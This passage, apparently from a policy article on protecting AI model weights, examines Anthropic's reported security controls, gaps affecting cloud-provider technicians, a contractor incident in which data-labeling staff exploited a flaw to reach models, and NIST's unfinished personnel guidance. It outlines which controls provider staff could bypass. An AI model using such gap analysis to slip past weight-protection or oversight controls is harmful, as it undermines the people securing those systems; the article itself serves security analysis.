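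The report lists ten notable controls, several of which govern people who log in through Anthropic's own systems. For example, a second employee must approve access to the weights, and only Anthropic-managed devices can log in to systems that contain them. A provider's hypervisor administrator or technician might not pass through either check. Limits on outgoing data could also slow provider staff, depending on who can change the limits. Another control stops anyone from writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's perimeter, but it relies on the cloud company's own tools.

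According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the 186-page report, Anthropic again left sophisticated insiders out of scope. It said no frontier developer yet meets the standard needed to stop such insiders and the most capable states. Anthropic expects the problem to grow, partly because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security is uneven. It again listed ten controls but redacted caveats on six without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether any concern providers.

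The August report also describes misuse by people at other outside firms. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, including one of its most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route had been open for several weeks when an outside tip revealed it. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. The contractors could use the models but did not reach the weights. They weren't provider staff, since their employers didn't house or run Anthropic's hardware, but Anthropic likewise relied on other companies to vet them.

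Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* page refers to a December 2025 Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from the policy and the Risk Reports, that also covers how the company protects model weights.

### Applying the test to other labs

The argument over Anthropic's wording doesn't show whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI have been clearer about provider staff. The same three people are a quick test of any lab's commitment. The lab should be able to say whether it expects to stop each of them, and whether that changes if a criminal group has paid them.

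Companies that own their data centers still face this difficulty. Google and Microsoft have both used agency technicians in theirs, so a promise by either company to guard against "employees" could leave out many of the people who open its servers. A promise that covers everyone with physical or administrative access, whoever employs them, would avoid this. Anthropic could have excluded the same people in its 2025 footnote but described them by their access, so that readers would know who they were.

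### The part that NIST left for later

Government guidance could give labs and providers a shared definition, but the NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson leaves personnel and buildings to a related initiative. A provider could therefore follow the whole draft without changing how it screens or escorts technicians.

The status of that initiative is unclear. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley's summary of the draft, gives no name or date for the initiative. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* announces an online workshop on July 22 and 23, 2026, whose topics include physical and personnel security, facility construction and the supply chain. NIST organized the workshop with a Defense Department computing program, partly to hear what the industry needs. The workshop is evidence that NIST is working on the subject, but NIST doesn't connect it to the initiative or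 promise a document on personnel in the announcement.

The missing part could matter more to provider staff than any lab's policy. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* notes that earlier NIST publications became requirements in federal contracts. If this guidance did too, a provider that serves the government would have to follow rules on who may enter the hall and who may administer the machines. A lab that rents ordinary commercial servers would benefit only if the provider applied those rules at all its sites, or if the lab wrote them into its contract with the provider.
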